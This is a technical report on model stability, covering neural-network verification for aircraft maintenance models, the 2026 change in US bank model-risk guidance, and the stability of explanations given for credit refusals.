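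According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the application of Article 15 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex. Aviation law is in section B, so neither date applies directly to aircraft models, and EASA's own rules will set their deadline.

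The Act leaves technical detail to standards. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the first part gives an overview and the second covers formal methods. The third part, which ISO/IEC circulated for comment as a draft, covers statistical methods. Treating the two kinds of method separately is sensible, because a proof covers every input in a region, while a statistical test estimates how often a model fails on inputs like those in the sample.

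### How a proof works

A verification tool typically works through these steps:

1. The engineer states an input box, which gives a range for every input.
2. The engineer states the range in which the output must stay.
3. The tool calculates bounds that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. If these lie within the allowed range, the property is proved.
4. Otherwise, the tool searches the box for a counterexample, meaning an input that takes the output outside the allowed range. A single one refutes the property.
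5. If the tool finds none, it splits the box into smaller boxes and repeats steps 3 and 4 on each.

Many tools search for a counterexample first, because the search is usually quick.

A tiny network is enough to see where the difficulty lies. Most of the networks in this section use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take the network

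ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x),

with x from 0.9 to 1.1 and an allowed output range of 0.8 to 1.2. For positive x, the network computes 2x − x, which is just x. Its true output range is therefore 0.9 to 1.1, and the property holds.

The simplest way to calculate bounds is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each part of the formula separately. ReLU(2x) lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and ReLU(x) between 0.9 and 1.1. This gives a lower bound of 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 for the difference and an upper bound of 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. These bounds exceed the allowed range, so the tool has not proved the property. The lower bound is too low because it combines the first term at x = 0.9 with the second at x = 1.1, and x cannot be both at once.

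Interval arithmetic is nevertheless sound, meaning it never "proves" a false property. Its bounds always contain the true range, so its only possible error is failing to prove a true property. In this example, the search in step 4 finds no counterexample because none exists, so the tool splits the box at 1.0. The lower half gives bounds of 0.8 to 1.1 and the upper half 0.9 to 1.2. Both fit within the allowed range, so splitting the box completes the proof.

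With a narrower allowed range of 0.85 to 1.15, the tool would need four boxes. With a range of 0.95 to 1.05, the search would immediately find an output outside the range, because x = 0.9 gives an output of 0.9.

Splitting takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of each of 216 inputs just once produces about 10⁶⁵ boxes. A practical tool therefore has to split selectively and start from tighter bounds.

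### Better bounds and complete methods

One improvement is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. If a tool stores the two terms as 2x and x, it can subtract them to get x, which gives the exact range without splitting. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, bounds each output from above and below with linear formulas in the inputs.

These formulas lose accuracy when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative within the box. For example, if the input z ranges from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line that never falls below the ReLU over that range is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, the ReLU gives 0 but the line gives 0.5. In a network with several layers, these overestimates add up, and later layers can enlarge them.

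Interval arithmetic and CROWN are incomplete without splitting, meaning they may end without an answer. A complete method always proves or refutes the property if it has enough time. One such method turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU whose input may change sign gets one of these 0-or-1 variables, which switches it between passing the input on and outputting zero. A solver then looks for an input that breaks the property. If it rules out every combination of switches, it has proved the property. But n switches have 2ⁿ combinations, so a hard case can take far too long even though the solver discards most combinations in large groups.

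### The bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, tested formal methods on a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the network's output on the ground. The project checked the model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. It also used formal and statistical methods to assess data quality.

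Engineers may require more of a model than a limit on how much its output changes. For example, they might require that the estimated life never increases when a vibration reading that indicates damage rises. A very stable estimator could still break this rule by slightly increasing its estimate as the reading rises. Such a rule also helps with explanation, because a mechanic can understand it without knowing about neural networks.

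The project's summary does not report the network's size, computing times, or the shares of properties proved, refuted or left undecided. It is good evidence that engineers can express useful maintenance requirements in a form that a tool can check, but it does not show how often the check succeeds. EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models and more inputs.

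### Airbus's stress model

A year later, *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) provided the kind of figures that had been missing, though for a different model. Airbus can use a detailed simulation to calculate the stress in an aircraft structure from the loads on it, but the simulation is too slow to run for every flight of every aircraft. The company therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. Each network estimates 81 stresses from 216 loads, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each. It has about 77,000 adjustable numbers, which is small for a neural network. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than those Airbus was preparing for use.

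Airbus had previously checked stability by trying random inputs around each test point. With 216 inputs this was slow, and it could never cover a whole neighbourhood. The new property says that if every load may change by up to 5 percent of its value, each of the 81 stresses must stay close to its original estimate:

- a stress between −10 and 10, in the model's scaled units, may change by at most 1;
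- a larger stress may change by at most 5 percent of its value.

The team calls this the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted region on a graph. A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

The team applied three methods in turn to 1,000 test points chosen to represent normal operation. First, an attack algorithm looked for counterexamples by following the network's slope. Where it found none, CROWN tried to prove the property, and a complete solver then checked the points that CROWN could not prove. The table shows the results for two of the five networks, one trained for two passes through the data and the other for 500.

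| | 2 training passes | 500 training passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the complete solver | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three methods | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for the complete solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

These times were measured on an Apple M2 Pro, a processor for personal computers. For the second network, the solver spent 307 of the 320 seconds on 23 points. The two networks are the same size, but the solver, when used alone, took four times as long on the second, so the number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify.

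The attack found a counterexample for every unstable point. Testing alone would therefore have classified every point correctly here, but nobody could have known that without the proofs. The poor record of defences against adversarial examples, described in the first section, is a reason not to assume that an attack will always find every unstable point.

More training did not make the network more stable. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that the training objective should include stability, and they were working on this when they published. The Lipschitz limits described for learned controllers are one way to do this.

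### Was the stability requirement right?

The failure rate is about 45 percent, but some of the failures may reflect the physics rather than a fault in the network. Suppose lift puts a stress of 100 on a part of the wing and the weight of the fuel puts −80 on it, so the total is 20. If the lift is 5 percent higher and the weight 5 percent lower, the total becomes 105 − 76 = 29. The correct answer has changed by 45 percent, so even a perfect model would fail the test.

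When stresses add up in this way, changing every load by 5 percent can change the total by more than 5 percent if some loads partly cancel others. A model that meets the requirement would then respond more smoothly than the structure does. The pH model in the first section carries the same risk, since a low gain would have been wrong there.

The limit also drops abruptly above a stress of 10. An output of exactly 10 is allowed to change by 1, but an output of 10.1 by only about 0.5. Ducoffe and colleagues found hardly any violations among outputs of 10 or below, so many of the stable points may simply be flights with low stresses. They suggest examining whether a looser limit would be feasible.

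Each counterexample is a specific set of loads, so engineers can check it by running the original and altered loads through the slow simulation. If the simulated stress also changes by 45 percent, the requirement is wrong for that output, and if it barely changes, the network is wrong. The team also found that some of the 81 outputs were much easier to attack than others, so engineers know where to begin.

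The acceptable error in a stress estimate also depends on how the estimate is used. A common rule of thumb is that the fatigue damage to metal from each load cycle grows with about the fourth power of the stress, so a 5 percent error in the stress becomes an error of about 22 percent in the damage. If a maintenance planner can tolerate only a 10 percent error in the damage, the stress may be off by no more than about 2.4 percent. The Airbus team's first version allowed the outputs to vary by the same percentage as the inputs. It therefore seems better to derive the output limit from the error that the maintenance decision can tolerate.

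### What verification tools can handle now

The tools have improved in the several years since both projects. The leading tools run on graphics processors, calculate bounds for many boxes at once, and split cases by whether a ReLU is on or off instead of dividing the input ranges. By 2025, the test problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, included an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 1,800 times as many as the Airbus network. For networks of that size, however, the tools can usually prove only that very small input changes are harmless.

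Besides the number of weights, another obstacle is describing the input changes to be checked. An input box describes noise on a load sensor well, but it doesn't describe fog. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year research project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, sorts changes to an image into levels, from single pixels to whole scenarios. A tool can check pixel noise directly, but to check fog, somebody must first write a formula for what fog does to every pixel. The proof then applies to real fog only to the extent that the formula is accurate.

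One of the project's three applications was a model that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10 percent wrong words regardless of accent, speaking speed or background noise. This target requires stable average performance, which is weaker than output stability. A model could meet it in a noisy cockpit and still turn "climb" into "descend" in one message. Formal tools cannot yet rule out such an error for a large speech model, and it would be hard even to define which recordings count as the same message.

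The network in the proof also differs from the program that runs in the product. Most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds after each step, and developers often simplify a trained network to fit on small hardware. In Issue 2, EASA asks companies to show that such changes have not harmed the properties they verified, and expects this to require formal methods. If a proof shows that the outputs of the two versions never differ by more than 0.01, a verified output range of 0.8 to 1.2 becomes 0.79 to 1.21 for the installed version.

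Checking the installed program directly is much harder. In 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on code for neural networks and their components, with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers solved 11 percent of the problems correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3 percent. A wrong verdict is worse than no verdict, because sound methods are meant to produce proofs that can be trusted.

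### The space between the tested points

Even where the tools work well, as Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge, results like Airbus's prove only that outputs stay within limits inside the boxes around the 1,000 test points. An aircraft will experience loads outside all of those boxes.

The boxes cover almost none of the input space by volume. As with the test grid in the first section, the number needed grows too fast with the number of inputs. If each of the 216 loads can vary by a factor of two, covering every combination takes 7²¹⁶ boxes. Most of these combinations will never occur, because loads caused by the same manoeuvre vary together, but nobody has precisely described the ones that can.

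Another option is to prove stability for the whole domain at once. The tool has to compare the outputs for any two nearby inputs, which in effect means analysing two copies of the network side by side. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial, covers such properties for networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. Proving stability for the whole domain can be practical when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, is another of the MLEAP project's applications. Neural networks for it have only five inputs, and researchers have proved properties of them over large parts of the input range since 2017. With 216 inputs, the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything.

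Statistics can fill part of the gap. If the 1,000 points are a fair sample of future flights, the result for the second Airbus network means that between 52 and 58 percent of future load cases would pass, with 95 percent confidence. Had all 1,000 passed, the failure rate would be below 0.3 percent with the same confidence. Each proof covers a whole neighbourhood, so 1,000 proofs cover more than 1,000 ordinary tests would. To show a failure rate below one in a million, about three million points would all have to pass. CROWN needed 3.4 seconds for 1,000 points, so checking three million would take less than three hours if it could settle every one.

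The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the sample is fair. The MLEAP Consortium tested several methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and found that none measured this directly and all needed careful expert interpretation. A new route or heavier cargo could also take an aircraft into conditions that were rare in the sample. The statistical limit would then no longer apply, even though each individual proof would still be correct.

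A simpler approach for a maintenance model is to run the check on each real case as it arrives. After a flight, the computer would estimate the stresses from the recorded loads and then try to prove that the estimate is stable in a box around those loads. CROWN is fast enough for this, taking a few thousandths of a second per case. If the proof failed, the airline would run the slow simulation for that case. The airline would not need to cover the space between test points, because each real case would have its own box. With the prototypes, nearly half of all cases would still need the simulation, so the approach becomes attractive only once the networks or the limits are better.

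Such a check would not by itself satisfy a regulator, since a stable estimate can still be wrong. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if people rely on those outputs without that verification. An airline could verify the outputs by simulating every case, but then it would not need the network.

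## US bank supervision: a test for unstable models, written in 2011 and dropped in 2026

EASA asks for evidence of stability across all the conditions a model is meant for, while US bank supervisors used to ask for something much simpler. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the harm that can result when a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a correct one. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

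The guidance told banks, among other things, to change a model's inputs slightly and check whether the output moved more than expected. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not mention this test.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version adopted in 2017, contains these steps:

1. Change inputs and parameters by small amounts, and check that the outputs stay within an expected range.
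2. Change several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions.
3. Try a wide range of values, including extreme ones, to find where the model stops working.
4. Evaluate the effect of the results on other models that use them.
5. If the model may be unstable in some circumstances, consider modifying it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach.
6. Repeat the checks periodically while the model is in use.

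Parameters are the model's coefficients. Changing them shows how much the output depends on numbers the bank could only estimate. This goes beyond output stability, which concerns changes in the input to a fixed model.

Under the guidance, unexpectedly large changes in the output "can indicate an unstable model", but they need not, because some models ought to respond sharply. The guidance called for the test only where it suited the particular model, and it set no numerical limit, so the bank had to choose the expected range itself. Choosing the range before running the test makes sense, because almost any result is easy to justify afterwards. Having somebody other than the developer choose it also helps, and the guidance generally called for validation by people with no stake in the outcome.

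### A test on a loss forecast

Suppose a bank has lent $1,000 million in mortgages and forecasts next year's loss as

loss = $1,000 million × p × s,

where p is the share of the lending that defaults and s is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover. At an unemployment rate of 4 percent, p is 2 percent, and it rises by 0.4 percentage points for each extra point of unemployment. At today's house prices, s is 25 percent, and it rises by one point for each 1 percent fall in prices. The forecast is $5 million.

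Statisticians round unemployment rates to a tenth of a point and often revise house price figures, so the analyst plans to test changes of 0.1 points in unemployment and 1 percent in house prices. Under the formula, the forecast should rise by about 2 percent for the unemployment change, 4 percent for the price change, and 6 percent for both. Allowing a little extra, the analyst records an expected range of $4.5 million to $5.5 million.

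But the program contains a rule that is not in the formula. The developer knew that defaults had risen sharply around 2008, when unemployment rose and house prices fell together. The program therefore doubles p whenever unemployment is above 4.05 percent and house prices have fallen by more than 0.5 percent.

| Unemployment | House prices | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | unchanged | $5.0 million |
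| 4.1% | unchanged | $5.1 million |
| 4.0% | down 1% | $5.2 million |
| 4.1% | down 1% | $10.6 million |

The model passes both tests that change a single input, and only the joint test reveals the jump. Some interaction is reasonable, because a borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless the house is now worth less than the debt. But it is not credible that a change of a tenth of a point in unemployment doubles the default rate.

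Explanations that change one input at a time have the same weakness. A manager reading one would conclude that an extra 0.1 percentage points of unemployment adds $0.1 million to the loss, which is true only as long as house prices don't fall.

Joint tests take little computing time if the analyst limits them to pairs. A model with 20 inputs needs 40 tests to raise and lower each input separately, and 760 to try every pair in every combination of raised and lowered values. At a hundredth of a second per run, the pairs take less than eight seconds. Trying every combination of all 20 inputs, with each one raised, lowered or unchanged, would take more than a year. The guidance specified only "several inputs", so banks had to choose the larger groups themselves. Inputs that tend to worsen together in a recession are an obvious choice.

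The example also shows why a bank should repeat the test. If the bank had run it when unemployment was 3.5 percent, the joint test would have raised the rate only to 3.6 percent, and the doubling rule would not have applied. The same unchanged model would pass one year and fail another.

Extreme values matter for a similar reason. A test around today's conditions does not show how uncertain the forecast would be in a recession. Raising the unemployment coefficient from 0.4 to 0.5 has no effect on the forecast at 4 percent unemployment, because the coefficient applies only to unemployment above that level. At 8 percent, with unchanged house prices, the same change raises the forecast from $9 million to $10 million.

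### Restricting or repairing the model

The best remedy here is to change the model so that p rises gradually as both conditions worsen. Until then, the bank could stop using the forecast when unemployment is near 4 percent, or compare it with a second model. It could also report a range. The 2011 guidance recommended reports that show estimates for different input values, and a manager who sees "$5.0 million to $10.6 million" understands the problem better than one who sees only "$5.0 million".

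Adding a safety margin may not be enough. A 20 percent margin would raise the forecast to $6 million, still far below $10.6 million. The guidance warned that such adjustments may be less conservative than they appear and suggested sensitivity analysis as one way to check them.

The 2011 guidance also told banks to record and analyse overrides, which are cases where staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. A high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision. Refineries could keep the same kind of record to help show whether operators really ignore soft sensors whose estimates jump.

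### Banks' models depend on each other

A loss forecast is often an input to other models. If the bank wants its capital to equal at least 10 percent of its loans, each extra dollar of expected loss reduces the lending it can plan by $10. Two small changes in the economic data, which raised the forecast from $5.0 million to $10.6 million, would therefore cut planned lending by $56 million. The lending team might see only that the loss forecast had doubled, and assume there was a good reason. This is why the guidance called for developers to examine the effect on later models as well as on the forecast.

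Models can also fail together even when none of them uses another's output. Suppose a bank forecasts losses on mortgages, credit cards and car loans with three separate models, each of which is typically wrong by $1 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about $1.7 million. If all three errors come from the same faulty unemployment figure and are in the same direction, the total is wrong by $3 million. Each model could pass its own sensitivity test, and the bank would notice the problem only if it changed the shared input in all three at once.

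### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the concern with dependencies but drops the tests.

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in inputs | Check that outputs stay within an expected range | No mention |
| Changes in several inputs at once | Look for unexpected interactions | No mention |
| Effect on models that use the results | Evaluate it during testing | No such test, but dependencies among models count towards total risk |
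| Corrective action | Consider changing, restricting or replacing a model that may be inaccurate or unstable | Consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that performs worse than expected |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No statement that the text is non-binding | No supervisory criticism |

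The new text does not contain the words "sensitivity" or "unstable". Testing may include trying a model on new data, comparing alternative assumptions and assessing the quality of the inputs. A bank could include a sensitivity test under one of these headings, but the text does not suggest doing so.

The change in what triggers corrective action may matter more. A bank that waits for poor performance before correcting a model relies on comparing past forecasts with actual losses. The mortgage model above could pass this comparison every year until the first time unemployment rose and house prices fell together, which is when the bank would most need a reliable forecast.

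The new guidance also applies to fewer models. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. But a simple model can also be unstable. The mortgage forecast uses only a few multiplications and one rule, and it still doubles after a tiny change. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's version of the old text generally applied to banks with $1 billion or more.

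The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of machine learning.

Despite the promise not to criticise banks, a footnote says that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, issued jointly with the FDIC, as part of an effort to focus supervision on the most significant risks. An examiner who objects to an unstable model will therefore probably have to link it to a serious danger to the bank, and not just show that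 the bank skipped a test.

### Why the agencies wanted a less prescriptive text

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. It argues that a practice suited to one bank may be unsuitable for another with different risks. In a press release quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, the OCC also spoke of reducing "unnecessary burden".

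The complaint about burden was about both what the old guidance said and how examiners used it. The guidance was never formally binding, but Davis Polk write that examiners long treated it like law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) mentions feedback that the guidance was applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at small local banks. In 2025 the OCC told such banks that they did not need to validate their models every year.

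Banks also argued that the old rules discouraged new technology. In the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, says that "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" came from applying guidance that predated generative AI, and that this made it harder for banks to innovate.

These are reasonable objections to some of the old text. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives examples of that text's highly specific directions, including annual reviews, detailed duties for boards, and pay tied to the quality of validation. The objections apply much less to the sensitivity test, which banks could skip where it did not suit the model and which let them choose the range. Neither Orrick nor Sullivan & Cromwell lists it among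 the burdens. The agencies seem to have dropped it because they shortened everything, not because anyone had found fault with it.

Making such a test compulsory still has drawbacks. A bank that sets its own range can choose one so wide that every model passes. If the supervisor sets the range instead, developers may smooth a forecast that should rise quickly at the start of a recession. A sensible compromise would be to require banks to record the range and the reason for it in advance, and to keep the results.

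### The critics' reply

The published criticism is mostly about AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework suited large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It adds that AI agents often work in networks, where one agent's output is the next one's input, so a mistake can spread. This is the old concern about models that feed other models, but the new guidance does not apply to these networks.

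The article supports the point with a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours. This is weak evidence about output stability, because a compromised agent is a far larger disturbance than a rounding error or a typo, but it does suggest that testing each agent separately is not enough.

Others disagree about the size of the gap. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. But according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

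Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, mainly for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework does not create requirements for banks (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*).

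Two points in Morrison Foerster's summary are relevant to stability. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which is the distinction between worst-case and average gain in the first section. Banks may also adapt their checks to non-determinism. Asking the same question ten times would measure this, but the equivalent of the 2011 test would be to reword the question slightly. (The section on drug manufacturing describes tests of language models on financial tasks.)

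### What banks do now, in the US and Europe

Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many still run sensitivity tests. Large banks have good reasons to keep running them. According to Orrick, the old guidance led to substantial investment in validation and documentation, and Sullivan & Cromwell think the new text can be read as approving the tailored programmes that banks already have. But banks are now free to drop the tests to save money, and new banks may never adopt them.

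The consultancy CRA (2026) says international approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. In the EU, the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to credit assessment from December 2027. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's separate principles on model risk have applied to banks since May 2024.

### Did the test prevent losses?

The 2011 guidance is good evidence of what supervisors wanted, but not that it worked. The American Banker article credits it with protecting economic stability for 15 years, but does not compare banks that followed it with banks that did not. The agencies' documents also contain no figures on its drawbacks, such as the cost of the tests or the number of models they wrongly rejected. Sullivan & Cromwell note that both texts took effect without prior public consultation, where banks and researchers might have supplied such figures.

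Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' models underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, according to the same American Banker article. A model can make that mistake and still respond smoothly to small changes, so it might well have passed the sensitivity test. Testing extreme values, as the 2011 guidance advised, would have been more likely to expose the error.

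Banks could produce better evidence from their own records. When a sensitivity test has led a bank to change or reject a model, the bank could run the original on data from later years to see which loans and reserves it would have recommended. Comparing the estimated financial results of those recommendations with what the bank actually earned or lost would give a rough value for the test.

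## Reasons for refusing credit: explanations that change when the application barely does

The sensitivity test that US bank supervisors dropped in April 2026 concerned a model's output. A lender that refuses an applicant also has to explain why, and the explanation can be unstable even when the output is not. Two people with almost identical applications may get the same score and refusal, but one is told the reason was income and the other is told it was credit history. They would then try to improve different things, and possibly neither would qualify the next time.

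### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons in writing or tell them how to get those reasons. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", and a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

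The bureau's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points that affect how a lender can use a complex model:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

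These rules are still in force, but the bureau has withdrawn its guidance on applying them to complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said a lender could not excuse missing or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. An endnote added that explanations calculated after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the explanations' accuracy. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said lenders could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it was the real one.

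The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this reduces the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The Act and the regulation did not change, so a lender that cannot give accurate reasons still breaks the law, though the bureau may be less likely to take action.

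Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three amendments, on policies with discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None concerns the duty to give reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the amendments, in which that duty is not at issue either.

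The campaign group Better Markets has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and complains that the OCC's new framework for bank examiners does not address unexplained refusals (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). The framework does list explainability among the factors in a system's risk, according to Morrison Foerster, but it does not focus on ordinary credit scores.

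Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A customer who corrects a small error and is refused again could test the stability of the explanation by comparing the two sets of reasons.

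### How a lender chooses the reasons

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. Lenders used attributions long before machine learning, because a traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor. A lender that requires at least 200 points, for example, would refuse an applicant with 190.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
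|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 58 | 60 | 80 |
| Share of credit limit used | 36 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Recent applications | 31 | 30 | 33 |
| Income | 35 | 32 | 37 |
| Total | 190 | 202 | 240 |

The official interpretation lets the lender choose reasons by finding the applicant's largest point shortfalls compared with either applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. If this lender states two reasons, the first comparison gives the share of the credit limit used (9 points short) and the length of the credit history (5 points). The second gives payment history (22 points) and the share of the limit used (14 points). Either letter would comply, so even when the score is a simple sum, there is no single correct list of reasons. A lender should therefore choose one comparison in advance and keep to it.

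Listing a fixed number of reasons also creates a jump, like the one at a decision threshold. If the letter gives two reasons, and the second and third largest shortfalls are 10.1 and 10.0 points, a trivial change in the application can swap them and change the second reason given. The regulation doesn't set the number of reasons, so the lender can avoid this by stating both when they are nearly tied.

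### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

In a complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the factors have no separate points to compare. Three kinds of attribution are common.

A gradient attribution is the slope of the score with respect to each input, with the other inputs held fixed, so it describes the effect of a tiny change in that input. Some versions multiply the slope by the applicant's distance from a reference value. Gradients are useless for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, because a tree's output is flat between its steps.

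LIME makes many random variations of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The user has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original. Two runs on the same application can give different explanations because the variations are random.

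SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory. It starts with a reference application and replaces its values with the applicant's, one at a time. It credits each input with the change in score when its value is replaced, averaged over all possible orders of replacement. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations of replaced and unreplaced values, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

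A scorecard adds up points, so the order of the factors makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the reference points. The two methods in the official interpretation are therefore both SHAP, with different reference groups.

### One score and two explanations

Suppose a lender rates income (a) and credit history (b) from 0 to 1 and uses the lower rating as the score:

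f(a, b) = min(a, b).

This rule makes sense if a high income cannot make up for a poor credit history and a good credit history cannot make up for a low income. The pass mark is 0.60. One applicant has ratings of 0.50 and 0.51, and another has 0.51 and 0.50. Both score 0.50, so the output is stable between them. The table gives each method's results for income and credit history, in that order. The first three rows are slopes, and the last two are shares of the 0.50 score.

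| Method | Applicant (0.50, 0.51) | Applicant (0.51, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| LIME, variations of about 0.002 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| LIME, variations of about 0.05 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Shapley values from zero | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The gradient moves all the responsibility from income to credit history. Narrow LIME does the same, while wide LIME averages over both sides of the boundary where the ratings are equal. Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a straight path from the reference to the applicant. For the first applicant, income is the lower rating along the entire path, so it gets all the responsibility.

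Shapley values don't change. If both ratings start at 0, replacing only the income rating with the applicant's leaves the score at min(0.50, 0) = 0. Replacing the credit history rating as well raises the score to 0.50, so credit history is assigned the full 0.50 in this order. Income is assigned the full 0.50 in the other order, so each rating's Shapley value is the average, 0.25.

The unstable explanation could harm the first applicant. If the lender mentions only income and the applicant raises that rating from 0.50 to 0.60, the score rises to 0.51 and the lender refuses again, this time because of credit history. The gradient was accurate for changes of up to 0.01, but the applicant needed a change of 0.10.

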